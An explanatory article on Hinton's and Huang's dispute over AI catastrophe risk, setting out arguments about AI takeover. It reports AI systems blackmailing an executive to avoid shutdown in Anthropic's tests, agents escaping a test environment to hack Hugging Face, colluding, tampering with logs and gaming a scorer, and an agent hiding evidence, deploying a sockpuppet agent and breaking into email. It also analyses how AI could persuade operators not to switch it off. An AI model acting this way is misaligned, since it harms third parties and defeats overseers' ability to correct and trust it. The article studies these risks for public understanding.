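# Geoffrey Hinton's reply to Jensen Huang on the risk of AI catastrophe (September 2026)

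## What did Hinton and Huang say, and who are they?

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped found modern artificial intelligence, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that AI development should slow down and that the risk of catastrophic harm from AI is 10–20%. He was answering Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had told the American network CBS a few days earlier that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. Hinton also said that Huang "has Trump's ears", meaning that the US president, Donald Trump, listens to him.

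Technology executives were already arguing in public about how fast to develop AI. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay in favour of a slowdown, which would mean deliberately slowing, but not halting, the improvement of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Huang wanted companies to move as fast as they safely could, and Trump had rejected calls for more AI regulation. By giving their numbers, Hinton and Huang were also taking sides on a practical question that companies and governments faced that month.

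### The NDTV interview

NDTV published its report on or about 22 September. CINA Radio's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* (2026) reproduces NDTV's syndicated version, which consists of a headline and two sentences. In the first sentence, NDTV reports that Hinton warned of serious and potentially fatal consequences unless someone checks AI development in time. In the second, it describes him as calling out Huang, "essentially calling him a profiteer". The two sentences don't include the 10–20% figure or the remark about Trump, and they give no timeframe for the danger.

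"Profiteer" is NDTV's word. NDTV puts "essentially" in front of it, which marks a paraphrase, and its item quotes nothing from Hinton about Huang's money or motives. Reporting that Hinton called Huang a profiteer would therefore go further than NDTV did. The warning of "potentially fatal consequences" is also a paraphrase, and a loose one, since it could mean anything from one death to the death of everyone.

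Only the headline attributes words to Hinton, and he had used them before. In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* (2025), he compared humanity to the owner of a "really cute tiger cub", who ought to worry unless he can be very sure that the grown animal will not want to kill him. He offered this as a way to grasp the problem emotionally. The owner is stronger only for now and does not know what the adult tiger will want, so he has reason to worry while he can still do something about it, even though the tiger may never attack. The comparison does not imply any percentage, so a reader can find it persuasive without accepting the 10–20% figure, or the reverse.

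Both men had spoken publicly about Trump before the remark about his ears. In June 2026 Huang told the Associated Press that Trump "calls me in the middle of the night" (Boak, 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*). Hinton had already complained on American television that the technology lobby wanted no regulation and "seems to have got to Trump on that", as The Daily Beast reported in *'Godfather of AI' Sounds Alarm on Trump's 'Crazy' Tech Strategy*. In the NDTV interview he named Huang specifically.

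### What Huang had said

Speaking of the year 2030, Huang told CBS, "There is a 0% chance that's going to be the end of ..." as quoted in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026). He called predictions of an AI catastrophe by that date irresponsible and without a basis in science. But in the same interview he called concerns about AI safety legitimate and said that companies should put engineering effort into addressing them.

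On CBS, Huang complained of people "stirring fear across America" and said that they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he added that he did not know what their motives were. Hong reads this as aimed at the leaders of AI companies, such as Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Hinton runs no such company, and it is not clear that Huang meant him. With NDTV's gloss a few days later, each side of the argument had been accused of having something to gain.

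In July, Huang told Axios that talk of AI being the end of humanity was "complete nonsense" (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026). He set no time limit on that claim, whereas his widely reported September figure of zero covers only the years to 2030. The July remark suggests that his doubts extend well beyond 2030, but he put no number on the longer period.

### What the 10–20% refers to

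A few terms are necessary before the figure means anything.

An AI catastrophe is harm from AI on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Hinton mainly warns of one form, an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back. In principle, a takeover could leave everyone alive, and people could use AI to cause mass death without any AI system taking control.

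Superintelligence is AI that is much better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Chess programs have beaten every human player for decades, but nobody calls them superintelligent, because they can only play chess. Hinton expects AI to become "much more intelligent than us", though he calls that a guess. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported his remarks from a New York conference.

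The 10–20% figure is a subjective probability, meaning it expresses how strongly someone believes a thing will happen. A motor insurer can estimate the chance of an accident by dividing last year's accidents by the number of drivers, but AI takeover has no past cases to count. A belief of 10–20% is roughly the confidence one would have in rolling a six with a fair die. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that Hinton said in mid-September that the risk of losing control is significant and that experts are guessing at the odds.

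What harm, then, and by when? "Catastrophic harm", the phrase attached to the NDTV interview, leaves both open, and accounts of Hinton's other statements do not agree with one another:

- In June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he gave a 10–20% chance of AI displacing and wiping out humans.
- The following month, in a conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, he estimated a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025).
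- In June 2026 Lichtenberg gave Hinton's view as a 10–20% chance of human extinction within 30 years.
- In October 2026 Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, had it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity "in the coming decades".

Most of these wordings are journalists', so it is hard to tell how much of the variation comes from Hinton. The percentage stays nearly the same even though the event and the deadline change. Extinction is a narrower event than catastrophic harm, and 30 years is longer than 20, so a strict forecaster would not expect the same number to fit every version. The safest reading of the September figure is that Hinton thinks there is roughly a 10–20% chance that AI does irreversible damage to humanity as a whole over a few decades. The year 2030 does not appear in any of the four versions.

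### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton is a British-Canadian researcher who spent most of his career on neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Programmers train it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs improve. CBS News traces today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to a method Hinton proposed in 1986 for predicting the next word in a sequence. For decades most of the field regarded neural networks as a sideline. That changed after Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012 with a neural network they had trained on two Nvidia graphics cards.

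Google bought Hinton's company, DNNresearch, in 2013, and he worked there until 2023. Fortune attributes his departure to worry about how anyone could stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad ends. Lichtenberg adds that loss of human control was already among Hinton's concerns when he left, and that Hinton said he regretted his life's work. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work on the foundations of AI. Newspapers routinely call him the "godfather of AI", a title he shares with a couple of colleagues.

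Broadcasters ask Hinton to put a number on the risk because of his standing. He knows as well as anyone how neural networks learn, which is relevant to whether they could develop aims that people did not intend. But forecasting what companies, governments and future machines will do over thirty years is a different skill, and a Nobel Prize in physics is not evidence that he has it or lacks it.

### Jensen Huang

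Huang co-founded Nvidia and runs it. The company became known for graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that draw the images in video games. Drawing an image requires many simple calculations at the same time, one for each small part of the screen. Training a neural network similarly requires repeated multiplication and addition across enormous tables of numbers, with most of the steps independent of one another. A GPU can do thousands of these steps at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few.

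In 2024 Hinton and Huang were among the winners of the VinFuture Prize, a Vietnamese science award, and Hinton said he was pleased that the judges had recognised Huang. He attributed the recent explosion in AI to research into better ways for networks to learn, the fast computation that GPUs provide, and huge quantities of data. He also credited Nvidia with the software that made its chips useful to researchers. The two men who quarrelled in September 2026 had depended on each other's work, and neither disputes that AI is powerful.

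Nvidia's chips now power much of the AI industry, and Hong describes the company as the most valuable in the world, with a market value that has risen with demand for AI. Huang therefore knows a lot about how fast the industry is building and what equipment it uses. But he also sells that equipment, and a slowdown in frontier models could mean fewer orders for Nvidia, which is presumably what NDTV meant by "profiteer".

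### The order of events

The exchange took about a month, and later retellings tend to make the order of events seem neater than it was.

- **12 September:** Amodei publishes his essay. His phrase for a slowdown is "pacing the frontier". Within about two days Hinton has joined the calls to slow down, as Wood reports.
- **14 September:** Trump telephones Huang, who is on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang puts him on speakerphone, and the president dismisses the dangers of AI as a "hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).
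- **About 18 September:** CBS releases Huang's "0% chance" remark.
- **About 22 September:** NDTV publishes its interview with Hinton.
- **23 September:** *The New York Times* releases an episode of Ezra Klein's podcast in which Huang attacks Hinton's forecasts by name.
- **13 October:** *The Guardian* publishes an interview in which Hinton answers that attack.

The date of the CBS remark is approximate. Hong refers to a Sunday interview, which would be 20 September, but Prokerala's *AI poses 'zero' pc risk of world's end by 2030* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS, included the quotation shortly after 11 a.m. Indian time on Saturday 19 September. That was the middle of the night on the American east coast, so CBS had almost certainly released the remark by the evening of the 18th.

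Hinton was on record supporting a slowdown by 14 September, several days before CBS released Huang's estimate of zero, and he had been giving the 10–20% figure for more than a year. He was replying to Huang in the NDTV interview, but with views he already held.

Nothing shows that Huang's podcast remarks were a reply to the NDTV report, though the episode appeared one day after it. In the episode, Huang said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." Song (2026), in the South Korean daily *Segye Ilbo*, describes Huang as responding to an estimate of Hinton's that came up in the conversation, a chance of about 10% that AI causes society to collapse. Huang called such talk irresponsible. Klein could have found a figure like that in many older interviews, and he may well have recorded the episode before NDTV published its report. Societal collapse is also another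 version of the harm, wider than extinction and possibly reversible, so Huang was not necessarily rejecting the claim Hinton had made to NDTV.

In *The Guardian*, by contrast, Hinton replied to Huang directly. According to Constantin, Hinton said he was not predicting anything specific but pointing to a serious risk. He argued that people would not get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. He also explained why he thinks an AI takeover differs from other technological accidents: "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance."

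## What is Huang's case for a zero risk?

Huang gave his figure to Jo Ling Kent, CBS News' senior business and technology correspondent. The network's first written report, CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026), came out on the evening of 18 September with "as fast as we can" in its headline. The full interview was due to air that Sunday. According to the summary in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity "in a few years" irresponsible and unscientific.

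Huang said "2030 is not going to be the end of the world" and then gave the 0% figure. Hong quotes this answer without the question. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) also omits the question, so it is unclear whether Kent or Huang chose the year. "The end of the world" is also narrower than AI catastrophe. If AI systems took permanent control by 2030 but left everyone alive, Huang could argue that his forecast had held.

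In interviews and stage appearances between January and September 2026, Huang argued that engineers can make AI safe, that extinction is science fiction, and that frightening people is itself harmful. He offers no calculation in the passages Hong quotes.

### AI as an engineering problem

Huang relied mainly on the claim that AI is software and that engineers know how to make software safe. He explained this at length to Ezra Klein in an interview at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara for the podcast released on 23 September. According to 董's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, Huang described AI as software and algorithms with an objective given by people and no will of its own.

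Much of the conversation concerned an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nvidia now owns the platform (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems*, 2026). According to Dina's *'Don't ship the product'* (2026), Huang treated the break-in as two engineering problems. One was containment, which requires testers to isolate agents properly. The other was alignment, by which he meant ruling out in advance some of the methods a program might use to meet its goal.

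Huang's model for solving both is chip design. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification, or checking that a design works as intended, and 20% into the design itself. He said most frontier AI labs put 80% into capability. He expects the balance to flip and thinks the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. He also supports third-party evaluators. In his view, an unsafe technology is not an advanced one, so safety work is part of progress.

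This is a serious argument, because the failures at OpenAI were specific, and people could diagnose them and look for fixes. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix such failures, since few customers want an agent that breaks into other firms' computers. Huang extends this reasoning even to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. In *黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026), another Wallstreetcn report, he breaks the idea down into familiar techniques, such as training a model on data that other models have generated. He says a company can do all this in-house but has to evaluate and test the result before releasing it.

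Chip engineers check a design against a written specification, but nobody has a comparable specification for an agent that can write code and use the internet. To tell such an agent what is off limits, its developers have to foresee what it might do. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and into another company's systems. Whether or not such software has a will, these agents pursued an aim by means OpenAI had not approved.

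A check before release would also have come too late, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, when OpenAI had not yet decided to ship anything. With self-improvement, the most capable systems would spend even longer inside the company before any customer saw them.

One incident is not enough to decide the question, and this one came nowhere near ending the world. A better test would be whether containment failures become rarer or more common as models improve. Labs could also plant a known fault in a model and see whether outside evaluators find it. If evaluators kept finding such faults in stronger models, the comparison with chips would be much more convincing.

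### Extinction as science fiction

Huang has used the phrase "science fiction" all year. In January, he complained on the technology podcast No Priors that "very well-respected people" had put forward an end-of-the-world narrative, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'*, which quotes Business Insider. He was more cautious then than later, saying it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the pessimists or the optimists entirely.

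In July, Huang told Mike Allen of Axios that government officials should consult more than "one or two" chief executives and should avoid restricting AI because of scenarios that have not happened. He was speaking in Fort Worth, Texas, at the opening of a new phase of a plant that makes AI systems for Nvidia.

This argument has considerable merit. People tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily picture it, and films have made a machine uprising very easy to picture. The scenario also requires a system to acquire a harmful aim, escape control and then defeat every human attempt to stop it, and each further step lowers the probability of the whole sequence. And if legislators write a rule for an event that has never happened, they have no past cases to test it against.

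But a resemblance to fiction is not evidence that something cannot happen. Waiting for a harm to occur before acting is reasonable when it recurs, as car accidents do, because each case teaches people how to prevent the next. People can't apply such lessons after an irreversible harm, so they have to prevent the first case by relying on tests, near misses and reasoning.

Even if Huang is right that the evidence for catastrophe is poor, the probability could still be above zero. Dina distinguishes between Huang's claim about evidence at the All-In Summit on 14 September, where he called apocalyptic predictions ungrounded in science, and his claim about probability on CBS. Huang would need a further premise to get from the first claim to the second, such as that no AI system will have the necessary abilities by 2030.

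Huang has not clearly made a case for zero risk, though his use of the word "superintelligence" may explain some of his confidence. 龙 reports that Huang told the summit superintelligence had already arrived in some fields. His example was a self-driving car, which he said has a tenth of the accident rate of human drivers and does not need to make him an omelette. That is much narrower than the superintelligence that worries Hinton, who does not claim that a car that can only drive will take over the world.

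Evidence about the intermediate steps towards a catastrophe would help here. A program breaking out of its test environment was common in science fiction before OpenAI's agents did it. Researchers can look for other steps, such as a model concealing its abilities or resisting being switched off. Huang would have grounds for a very low estimate if they searched hard in increasingly capable models and found nothing, but dismissing the risk as science fiction would be a weak answer if such behaviour became more common.

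### The harm done by fear

Huang also argues that talk of doom is harmful in itself, and he has described the harm in several ways:

- In the same January podcast, he said the "doomer" narrative had done "a lot of damage" and was not helpful to people, industry, society or governments.
- In March, after a question about Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon, he said, "Warning is good, scaring is less good." Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) connects the advice with his views on national security.
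- In May, Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*, reported his concern that apocalyptic warnings could create shortages of critical workers.
- In July, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), he argued that overreaction could slow the adoption of AI and weaken America's competitive edge.
- In September he told Klein that frightened young people might not go to college, as Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reports.

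The argument about American strength depends on adoption. A country benefits from AI when its firms and workers use it, so if Americans are too frightened to use it, the United States could fall behind a rival even while its companies build the best models. People who warn about AI seldom consider the harm from delayed adoption, which is easy to miss. If a useful medical tool arrives five years late, patients suffer in the meantime, but nobody can identify which ones it would have helped.

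None of this bears on whether the warnings are true. Shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre can cause a crush even if the building is on fire. Several of Huang's examples also concern warnings about jobs, not Hinton's warning about AI takeover. The students he worries about fear that AI will take their future jobs, and Ma places his remark about worker shortages in a dispute over mass unemployment. Someone could accept that predictions about jobs have scared people away from useful careers and still take Hinton's warning seriously.

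Huang told Axios that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. That comparison holds only if the chance of catastrophe is already tiny, because a country can recover from slow adoption, with some losses, but nobody recovers from extinction. Huang therefore can't use the harm done by fear to show that the risk is zero, since he has to assume it is close to zero to make the comparison. But his belief that scaring people is harmful might explain why he says "0%" in public where he might privately say "very unlikely".

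The claim about adoption can at least be measured. Researchers could ask firms that do not use AI whether the reason is fear, cost or lack of need, and could compare college enrolment across subjects that people believe AI threatens to different degrees. Neither Axios nor Scribner quotes any such figures from Huang.

### Does zero fit with "don't ship the product"?

Huang's other statements sound less certain than "0%". Dina reports that he advised any company that felt it had lost control to "pause or pace" what it was doing. The date of this remark is uncertain because the headline puts it in August, but Dina mentions it directly after describing the All-In Summit, which took place in mid-September.

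Huang's position changed less in the CBS interview than Dina suggests. Dina, writing on 19 September from an excerpt, reads the interview as a hardening because Huang wanted the industry to go as fast as it could "irrespective of anyone else". Hong's fuller quotation ends with "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." Huang also told CBS that compromising safety "can't happen", and the Indian news agency IANS reports him saying that firms should hold back systems that are unready or unsafe.

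Accounts of the summit also conflict. Dina writes that Huang did not adopt Trump's word "hoax" for fears about AI. But *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), from the same outlet, reported that Huang agreed with the president, and 龙 writes that after the call Huang praised Trump for seeing through the hoax. The Straits Times adds that Huang acknowledged the courage of an Anthropic whistleblower at the event while complaining that the panic creates a false choice.

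Huang went further than pacing when he spoke with Klein. "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product," he said. If labs claimed they had no way to contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down", because "the cost to humanity, the damage is too great".

Some of this may just be how Huang talks. His biographer, Stephen Witt, says that Huang often contradicts himself, and passes on a friend's explanation that he is thinking out loud and not trying to stay on message (Pogue (2026), in *Jensen Huang is a Family Man*). Witt gave that interview in April, before the September remarks. Huang's way of talking is a reason not to put too much weight on the exact figure, but he expressed his belief that engineers can control AI at the summit, on CBS and with Klein, so it is clearly more than a passing thought.

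The statements fit together if the risk is conditional. Suppose that a catastrophe can happen only if at least one lab loses control of a dangerous system and carries on regardless. Then:

chance of catastrophe = chance of such a failure × chance that the failure leads to catastrophe

As an example with invented numbers, if five labs each independently have a 99% chance of either keeping control or stopping in time, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. If one such failure in a hundred leads to catastrophe, the overall risk is about 0.05%, or one in 2,000, which many people would call zero in conversation. If one failure in four leads to catastrophe, the risk is about 1.2%, which is much harder to call zero.

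Huang can therefore tell labs to stop if they lose control and still consider the danger negligible, provided he expects them to keep control or stop. He also made his remark about shutting them down in response to a hypothetical. He may have meant that labs that keep working evidently do not believe their experiments are uncontainable. But he cannot easily defend a literal zero, because that would require certainty about how every lab will behave until 2030.

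Huang says the companies are the ones in control. "These are companies with agency," he told Klein, and they can decide not to launch. Klein had cited a letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees described each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Huang replied that nobody is pushing them to release untested products. He and the employees could both be right, because a company can be free to hold a model back and still expect to lose customers to a rival that does not. In that situation, its managers might persuade themselves that the model is ready.

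Huang says most labs still put four times as much effort into capability as into evaluation. He expects that to change, but the risk can be zero by 2030 only if it changes in time. 董 also reports a promise that Nvidia's computing power will not go to systems whose evaluation leaves people out, which would make Nvidia one of the controllers too.

Huang's other safeguard is the law. He wants the authorities to apply existing rules, and he told Klein that a lab that damaged the world would face enormous civil and perhaps criminal liability. That liability gives managers a strong reason to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, where victims can sue and the company can pay. It protects much less against a catastrophe, because the damages could exceed the company's assets, and after an AI takeover there might be no court able to enforce them.

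## Why does Hinton think AI could take control?

Huang treats AI as software, but Hinton thinks people control AI very differently from ordinary software. In One Decision's podcast interview *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he pointed out that a programmer can change how an ordinary program behaves by editing a few lines. A neural network gets its behaviour from data, so he compared people's control over it to a parent's control over a child. A parent can influence a child with rewards, punishments and a good example, but can't directly edit the child's behaviour.

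Hinton expects AI to become much more intelligent than people, and to seek control because control helps with almost any task. He thinks it could then get control largely by talking. But in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he also says "We're all just making guesses" and calls people who are very confident of either a good or a bad outcome "crazy".

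### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton thinks digital networks may be a better form of intelligence than brains. He explained why in his 2025 conversation with Nicholas Thompson, which Digital Watch transcribed.

Suppose a company makes a thousand copies of one network and gives each copy a different part of the training data. Each copy calculates a gradient, which is a list of small adjustments, one per connection, that would have improved its answers. The company averages the thousand lists and applies the result to every copy, so each copy learns from the data given to all of them. This works because the copies are identical, so each connection does the same job in every copy. No two brains match in this way, so people have to share what they know through words. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, while networks with a trillion connections can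 share trillions of bits each time they average their gradients, which is at least ten billion times as much.

That ratio exaggerates the practical difference. Most of the adjustments are tiny, and a hundred-bit sentence such as "the bridge is out" can be very useful despite being so short. Companies also use this kind of sharing mainly in training. Once they release a model, its connections mostly stay fixed, and copies that work together have to exchange messages, as people do. But the mechanism is ordinary engineering, and it helps explain how one model can contain more knowledge than any person has.

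Thompson asked Hinton about the objections of Yann LeCun, another of the "godfathers of AI", who thinks today's systems cannot become that powerful. LeCun argues that they learn mostly from text, lack a world model (an internal picture of how things work) and cannot plan. Hinton replied that AI was improving in all these areas. He partly agrees with LeCun about text. He told Zhao that text is an inefficient way to learn about physical space, and that a system that could see and handle objects would learn much faster. Later evidence on planning supports Hinton, because OpenAI's agents kept up a coordinated project for several days in July 2026.

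Hinton also thinks that recursive self-improvement without human intervention is close. According to Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, he does not want companies to reach this point without sufficient regulation and safety systems, because superintelligence might follow quickly.

None of this explains why a very capable system would act against people.

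### Why an agent would seek control

To be useful, an AI agent has to set itself subgoals, which are smaller goals that help it achieve the one people gave it. Hinton's usual example is that anyone who wants to get from Switzerland to North America first has to get to an airport.

Most subgoals are as harmless as that, but two of them help with nearly any task. An agent cannot finish a job if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to keep running. It can also do most jobs better with more access, money or authority, so it has a reason to gain control. In August 2025 Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that smart AI systems would "very quickly" develop both subgoals (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Nobody has to program them in, and the agent does not have to fear death or enjoy power. Hinton called self-preservation an "instinct" when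 speaking to Thompson, then withdrew the word because he thinks the system would work out that it needs to survive.

*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports a fuller example that Hinton gave *The Atlantic* in September 2026. People ask an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Greater intelligence therefore makes a crude misunderstanding less likely, but a system can understand what people want without caring about it. Hinton says that the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". He added that an AI much smarter than people would often take control anyway "because that's the way to get stuff done". Taking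 control for that reason would not require any ill will towards people.

LeCun's other objection, which he has long made, is that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In his view, people have that wish because they evolved as social animals, and a machine has no such history. As Thompson paraphrased him, engineers would have to design bad intentions into the system.

Hinton agrees with Huang that a system's intelligence does not determine its aims. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are "two very different things" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The two men disagree about whether a system with a harmless aim would seek control in order to achieve it.

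Hinton's reasoning here leaves out the effort and risk involved in gaining control. Owning the airline would make it easier to get to North America, but it wouldn't be sensible for a traveller to try to buy it. Similarly, an agent with a small task, a deadline and a good chance of being caught has little to gain from seizing control. The argument is much more persuasive for an open-ended goal, such as reducing carbon dioxide, and for a system capable enough to take control easily. Experiments are needed to find out how far it applies to the agents that companies actually build.

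### The blackmail tests

Hinton's favourite evidence for self-preservation is a test that Anthropic ran in 2025. As he tells it, researchers showed a model emails revealing that an engineer was having an affair, then told it that the engineer was about to turn it off and replace it. The model came up with a plan to blackmail the engineer.

Anthropic described the design in its June 2025 report *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers had 16 models from several developers each handle email at an invented company. The model could learn from the messages that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut it down that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%, so the behaviour was not specific to one company's training.

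Hinton told Zhao that a model in this position will "just spontaneously" decide on blackmail, which is too strong. The researchers had written a scenario in which the model had a motive, a secret to use and hardly any legitimate way to avoid replacement. The high rate of blackmail in that scenario can't be used to estimate how often it would happen in a real office, and Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

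The researchers also checked whether the models were playing a part, since an affair and a five o'clock deadline resemble the plot of a thriller. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it had written in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it had written that it was in a test. If it had been playing a part, the opposite pattern would be expected. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else may account for part of the gap.

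Hinton gives two explanations of the blackmail without separating them. He told Thompson that the model learned the tactic from internet text, and also that it figured out that blackmail would keep it running. If imitation is the main cause, better data should help, and Hinton wants companies to stop training models on material such as the diaries of serial killers. If the model reasons from a goal to blackmail, cleaner data will help less, because a capable system could rediscover the tactic. Only the second explanation supports his argument about subgoals, and the test does not show which is right.

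### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company, while OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well AI can exploit software flaws. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research and two staff members of the third-party evaluator METR later spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done.

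*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the evaluation. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting such cheats, sometimes by trying to tamper with logs. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack, according to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*.

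Hinton cites the incident because the agents figured out how to collaborate and conspired to deceive the researchers, though their instructions were only to exploit a software flaw. It fits his account of subgoals because the agents turned to the attack while pursuing a different goal.

The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence that agents seek control. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* recounts that OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR later concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Neither account describes them as trying to stay in operation or gain power over people. They were also taking a hacking test, so a break-in was close to the work OpenAI had set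 them. About 500 of the agents did not join the attack. One refused outright and called another agent's activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*.

The motive is also uncertain because the investigators had to infer it largely from the agents' own records, some of which may not be genuine. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

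The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies. According to Ma, OpenAI disclosed more hacks in September, including some that took place after it had added safeguards. This counts against Huang's view that engineers can be relied on to solve containment, although two months is a short time to judge their work.

### Taking control by talking

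Hinton gave One Decision two reasons why people might not be able to turn off a dangerous AI system. By the time AI is superintelligent, people may have put it in charge of allocating work to data centres, so it might be able to interfere with the switch. It could also persuade whoever controls the switch not to use it. He told Zhao that it would explain that without AI the electricity would stop working and the world would starve. As a precedent, he cites the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, saying that Trump invaded the building without going there, just by talking to people.

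In both of those 2025 interviews, Hinton rated AI as almost or about as persuasive as a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, have since found that it is more persuasive than experts. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or AI persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

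| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

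The AI seems to have won by writing more. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Five to ten months later, the shift in views the AI produced had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers detected no lasting effect on donations.

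These results support Hinton's claim that AI can be better at persuasion than people, but they don't show that it could talk people out of switching it off. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, and they measured views on public policy and gifts of up to a pound. A trained operator who expects manipulation is harder to persuade than a survey participant. The finding about volume also suggests that limiting a suspect system to short, slow messages could be a defence. That might not work against a superintelligent system, which could perhaps persuade people with fewer, better arguments.

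A system's chance of avoiding shutdown also depends on how many operators must agree to turn it off. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. Suppose, as an illustration, that a system had the same 48% chance of persuading each of five independent operators to leave it on. If any one of them could turn it off, it would have to persuade all five, and its chance would be about 2.5%. If all five had to agree to turn it off, it would need to persuade only one, and its chance would be about 96%.

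Hinton's comparison with the Capitol also has a weakness, because Trump was speaking to supporters who had trusted him for years, while the AI in these experiments was talking to strangers. But hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots every week, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, and some may come to trust them.

An agent has also reportedly used social pressure without being told to. At the Toronto lectures, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, described a safety evaluation of Claude by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Field, the agent had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in its way, it hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email.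 Field does not say whether the maintainer gave in. Like the attack on Hugging Face, the deception began with an assigned challenge.

### Babies and mothers

Hinton assumes that a superintelligent system could take control if it wanted to. He told One Decision that he sees no chance of building AI that is smarter than people but unable to wipe them out, and he makes the same point with his tiger cub analogy. If he is right, safety depends on what the system wants, and he looks for cases in which a much less intelligent being controls a much more intelligent one. In 2025 he said he knew of only one, a baby controlling its mother. By the time of the Toronto lectures, he was saying more cautiously that there are "not many examples in nature".

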